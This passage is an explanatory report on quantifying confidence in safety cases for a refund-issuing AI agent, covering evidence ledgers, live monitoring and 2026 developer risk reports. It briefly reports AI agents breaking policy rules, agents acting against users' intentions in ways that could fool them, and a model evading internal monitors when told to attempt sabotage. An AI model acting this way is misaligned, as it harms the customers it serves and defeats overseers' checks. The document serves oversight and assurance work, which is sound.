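| Confidence that all four claims hold | Posterior probability needed from the runs | Clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 4,750 |
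| 99% | 96% | 5,000 |
| 97% | 97.9% | 5,800 |
| 96% | 99% | 6,600 |
| 95% or less | 100% or more | No number is enough |

To be 99% sure of all four claims together, the engineers would need to be about 99.7% sure of each.

Knowing how a claim might fail can justify higher confidence in the safety case. Suppose the only serious doubt is about detection, and the engineers can show that the checking program catches at least half of all forbidden refunds. Even if it catches only half, 4,750 clean runs give a 69% probability that θ is below the limit. Setting q = 0.69 raises the overall confidence from 0.855 to about 0.92.

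Bloomfield and Rushby give a similar formula for the risk itself, which they take from guidance on software in nuclear plants:

R = P_ok × R_ok + (1 − P_ok) × R_fail

Here P_ok is the probability that the argument is right, R_ok is the risk if it is, and R_fail is the risk if it isn't. After 4,750 clean runs, the mean violation rate under the model is 0.00042, which we use as R_ok. If P_ok is 0.9 and the engineers guess that 1% of runs would be violations if the argument failed, the overall risk R is about 0.0014. Ten times as many clean runs would lower R only to 0.0010, but halving the doubt about the argument, so that P_ok is 0.95, would lower it to 0.0009. At this stage the shop gains more by checking its log and its states than by running more tests.

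### The dispute over numbers

The 95% comes from a log and a stated prior, whereas the 90% is a judgement about the argument. Safety engineers disagree about whether to put a number on that judgement.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method to part of a published safety case about cyberattacks. In this method, assessors check the logic of the argument, then look for objections, and only then assign probabilities. The claim was that a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. With invented but plausible inputs, confidence was 48% for detecting the attack, 81% for revising the safety case and 56% for shutting the system down. Multiplying these probabilities gave about 20% confidence in the whole claim. Adding up the doubts instead,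 which requires no assumption about how the steps depend on each other, gave zero confidence.

Barrett and colleagues then calculated that 95% confidence in this one fragment would require about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components, which they expected to be very hard to reach for claims about future events. They also noticed that every extra claim lowers overall confidence, so a more thorough safety case tends to score worse. To make the inputs less subjective, they used language models instead of experts in a Delphi exercise, a structured procedure for collecting expert estimates. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but they can still be wrong. The paper cites interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom viewed quantitative methods negatively and one positively. Barrett and colleagues still recommend trying to quantify confidence, because looking for the numbers improved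 the safety case.

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend those two rules for general use. Instead, they choose a rule according to how the sub-claims are related. For three sub-claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%, their rules give very different totals.

| Relation between the sub-claims | Rule | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | 55% |
| All needed, independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
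| Each covers a separate, equally important part | Take the average | 85% |
| One covers everything the others cover | Take the highest | 90% |
| Independent ways of removing the same doubts | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The choice of rule therefore affects the answer far more than changing any input by a few percentage points. In Barrett and colleagues' example, each step relies on the one before, so Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplication was correct and the confidence is about 22%.

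The shop needs all four supporting claims to hold, so it should multiply their conditional probabilities or add the doubts. Averaging the probabilities would be a serious mistake. If the claims were independent and the engineers were 99% sure of three and 50% sure of the fourth, the average would be 87%, but the probability that all four hold would be about 49%.

Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, raised this kind of objection in 2016, after finding that published methods could hide one very weak claim among many strong ones. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers using their method would reject the weak claim on logical grounds before calculating anything. That reply is convincing if confidence in the weak claim is 50%, but reviewers might well accept a claim at 90%, and an average of 97% would still hide it. Reviewers therefore need to see the separate figures as well as the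 combined one.

Feakins and colleagues doubt that many quantitative methods from safety engineering will work for systems as uncertain as the most capable AI models. Their example is formal methods, which use mathematical proof and already struggle with ordinary software. The shop avoids that difficulty because it counts outputs and doesn't try to prove anything about the language model's internals, but its claim that two states are enough is the kind of simplification they distrust. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. *Defeater Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard record for objections to a safety case, adds that people can manipulate confidence measures to create an illusion of rigour.

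Past decisions offer examples both for and against using numerical estimates. Bloomfield and Rushby recount that before the Challenger disaster, engineers worried about the shuttle's seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that left out much of the uncertainty. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the words "fair chance" in different ways, and the confusion contributed to a major strategic failure.

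It makes sense for the shop to report the 95% and the 90% separately, because a reader who sees only 0.855 can't tell how much of it comes from 4,750 runs and how much from the engineers' opinion. The judged figures are most useful for comparison, such as finding which supporting claim limits confidence most.

### A ledger for evidence from agent runs

In October 2026, Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, proposed a ledger for keeping different kinds of evidence apart. Each entry names a deployment, a requirement and one of three standards of proof:

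- An exact entry requires the agent to meet the requirement on every run, under stated assumptions.
- A suite entry requires a named set of test runs that exercise the requirement and never break it.
- A risk entry requires an upper bound on the probability of a violation, at a stated confidence, for a named distribution of runs.

Huang then classifies each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. The shop's clean runs satisfy a suite entry on their own, but satisfy a risk entry only together with the four supporting claims, which the shop would list as assumptions.

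Huang tried the ledger on 456 recorded runs of a telephone company's customer-service agent, with four attempts at each of 114 tasks. The benchmark, which scores outcomes, failed 231 of the runs. After Huang added a check of nineteen rules from the company's policy, a check on the agent's reasons and a warning monitor, 407 runs had at least one flag. That count leaves out a twentieth rule, about formatting, which the agent broke in 452 runs. One rule forbids the agent from restoring a phone line after seeing that its contract has ended. This situation arose in 32 runs. The agent broke the rule in 30 of them, and the benchmark scored 22 of those 30 as successes.

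A bound on the probability of failed outcomes does not bound the probability of broken rules. If u is an upper bound on the probability of a failure that the scoring catches, and b is an upper bound on the probability of a violation that it passes, then the probability of a violation is at most u + b. Repeating the outcome test can lower u but gives no information about b.

A count of zero violations can still mislead. Another rule requires the agent to check a customer's data usage before selling more data, and the agent followed it in all 181 runs where it applied. In one of those runs, the agent checked, told the customer they had plenty of data left and then sold them a top-up anyway. In the shop's safety case, a similar gap between following the rule and avoiding harm would undermine the sub-claim that the forbidden refund covers the harms that matter.

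A clean record is also weaker evidence when the runs repeat the same tasks. In 456 runs of 114 tasks, the agent never broke a rule against making more than one tool call per message. Treating all the runs as independent gives a 95% upper bound of 0.66% on the violation rate, but Huang treats only the tasks as independent and gets 2.6%. If the shop's 4,750 runs came from only 1,000 different requests, the same reasoning would raise its whole-run confidence bound from 0.0006 to 0.0030.

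Huang did not produce an upper bound on the overall risk of breaking the policy. None of the methods in the trial gives one, and b has not been measured, so the ledger lists that entry as unaddressed.

### Adding runs from live use

Feakins and colleagues describe a safety case as a document that engineers maintain until they retire the system. The shop should therefore add live runs to the record. A live run counts as much as a test run if it comes from the same deployment, is equally independent of the others, and would have revealed a violation just as reliably. The shop should add every live run or a random sample of them. If it looked only at runs that led to complaints, it would miss most improper refunds, because customers who receive too much money have little reason to complain.

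If live checks catch only 80% of forbidden refunds, 10,000 clean live runs count as about 8,000. Adding these to the 4,750 test runs lowers the bound to about 0.00037.

A fault in the checks can go unnoticed for a long time. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier and revised a past risk assessment as a result. If the shop's checking program had failed for eleven months of a year, only the clean live runs from the remaining month would count.

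Agents can also hide what they do. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their user's intention. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review, but it never effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs. The list includes only discovered incidents, so it can't show how many went unnoticed.

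The claim can still hold after a live violation. One forbidden refund straight after the 4,750 clean runs would raise the bound to 0.0013, and the unchanged agent would need about 1,550 more clean runs to bring it back to 0.001. But an agent whose violation rate is half the limit would produce five violations in the next 10,000 runs on average. With five violations and full detection, the bound over the whole record would be 0.0008, and the claim would still hold.

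A broken supporting claim needs a different response from a violation. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) distinguishes qualitative methods, in which an objection either refutes a claim or leaves it unchanged, from methods that adjust a numerical confidence. The shop needs both, because it can update the posterior after a violation, but if it finds a gap in the log, it should suspend the claim until it knows which runs the gap affects.

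### After a change to the agent

Huang treats any change of model, prompt or tools as a new deployment, and requires a separate argument for reusing evidence from the old one. For the refund agent, that argument depends on what changed.

| Change | What happens to the old counts |
|---|---|
| New language model or instructions | They describe a different agent, so they can enter only the prior, at a weight the shop has to justify |
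| New tool | The same applies, and they contain no evidence about outputs that need the tool |
| New payment service | Output counts may still apply if the agent reacts to failures as before, but the shop has to count moves between W and R again |
| New definition of a forbidden refund | The shop can rescore stored runs if the agent's own instructions stay the same |
| Better checking program | The shop can run it on the stored runs |

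When an agent gains a new tool, keeping the old counts can make the bound on misuse of that tool far too low. Suppose the agent becomes able to issue store credit, and the assessor adds "improper store credit" to each row with a prior parameter of 1 but keeps the old counts. The 95% bound on this output in W would be about 0.003% per step, as if the agent had declined to issue improper credit more than 90,000 times, when it had no way to issue credit at all. Without the old counts, the bound is 53%.

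The shop can also keep the old requests and discard the old outputs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with a released model, removed one of its replies and had a new model write a replacement. They used the rate of bad replies from the new model to forecast its rate after release. Over 60 comparisons, forecasts generally fell within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

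For GPT-5.4 they fixed forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the live results. On average the forecasts were no better than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model, though they did better where rates changed substantially. The worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, when the rate in use was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The largest errors arose mainly because the simulation didn't fully reproduce real use, including tools. The shop's agent uses tools constantly, so its forecasts could be wrong for the same reason. With an error of the same size, a forecast of 1 violation in 10,000 runs would mean an actual rate of about 2 in 1,000. Replayed requests can show which behaviours have changed, but the shop still needs complete runs with working tools for its bound.

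### When to recalculate and when to stop

A Bayesian assessor may recalculate the bound at any time, provided the record is complete and the prior was fixed in advance. Live use makes it tempting to leave runs out of the record, because there are always more of them.

Suppose the shop restarts its count after every violation, without changing the agent, and declares success after 3,000 clean runs in a row. An agent whose true rate is 0.0015, 50% above the limit, has about an even chance of passing within 41,000 runs, or about four months at 10,000 runs a month. By then the complete record would contain about 60 violations, and no reasonable prior would support the claim.

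Choosing the publication date based on the results has a similar effect. An assessor who recalculates every week but publishes only in a good week will tend to report bounds that are too low for agents near the limit. The shop should fix its review dates in advance and also recalculate after any violation, any change to the agent, or any clear shift in how often the agent enters recovery. Each review should cover all the runs from that deployment.

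### What developers reported in 2026

AI developers stated their main risk findings in 2026 in forms other than a probability bound per run. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) argues about sabotage claim by claim, starting with prior expectations, based on earlier models and training incentives, that resemble an informal prior. The company gives its overall estimate in words. In August it raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" after cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

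OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives more statistics, including 95% confidence intervals for tests in which attackers try to make the model provide harmful help. But OpenAI chose difficult prompts for these tests and warns that the results don't represent ordinary use. The main result for agents comes from a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the previous model.

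That comparison between two models does not set an upper limit on either one's violation rate. With no violations in 54,000 independent tasks, the 95% confidence bound would have been about 1 in 18,000. To calculate the actual bound, a reviewer would need to know the number of genuine violations, the share that the monitor misses and how OpenAI selected the tasks. The share missed matters because OpenAI also found that Astra can sometimes evade its internal monitors when told to attempt sabotage. According to a later note in the card's change log, the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

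Williams and colleagues come closest to the shop's approach, because they publish numerical rates and check them after release. But each forecast is a single estimate, so it doesn't show how much higher the true rate might be.

### What to report and what to ask

A safety case that relies on a Bayesian bound should report:

- **The deployment:** the model version, instructions, tools, permissions and setting, with the date of the last change to each.
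- **The claim:** the forbidden outputs, the limit, the length of a run and the conditions of use.
- **The record:** all runs, steps and violations by state, the number of different tasks, and every run left out, with the reason.
- **The model:** the states, the rule that assigns them, and the results of any tests for memory.
- **The prior:** its parameters, the evidence behind them, whose belief it expresses and when that person or group fixed it.
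- **The result:** the posterior mean, the 95% bound and the probability that the claim is true, next to a confidence bound that needs no prior.
- **The sensitivity:** the range of bounds under other defensible priors, numbers of states and mixes of conditions.
- **The supporting claims:** the evidence for each one, the confidence in it, and what happens to the bound if it is false.
- **The upkeep:** the review dates, the events that trigger an earlier review, and the person who can suspend the agent.

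*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask a developer how confident it is in its top claim, or at least which parts of the case it considers weakest. Ideally, reviewers decide for themselves which parts are weakest before they read the developer's answer. The DeepMind case contained no such analysis. For an agent like the shop's, a reviewer should also ask:

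1. Would the claim still pass if the prior were one that a sceptical outsider could accept?
2. How many violations did the engineers plant to test the log, and how many did it miss?
3. Which conditions in use had the fewest test steps, and how common could they become?
4. Can one run affect another through notes, files or shared tools?
5. Has anyone restarted the count, changed the list of outputs or merged states since seeing the results?
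6. Which old runs does the record include, and what has changed in the agent since then?
7. Which objections did the developer dismiss, and on what assumptions?
8. What result would make the developer withdraw the claim?
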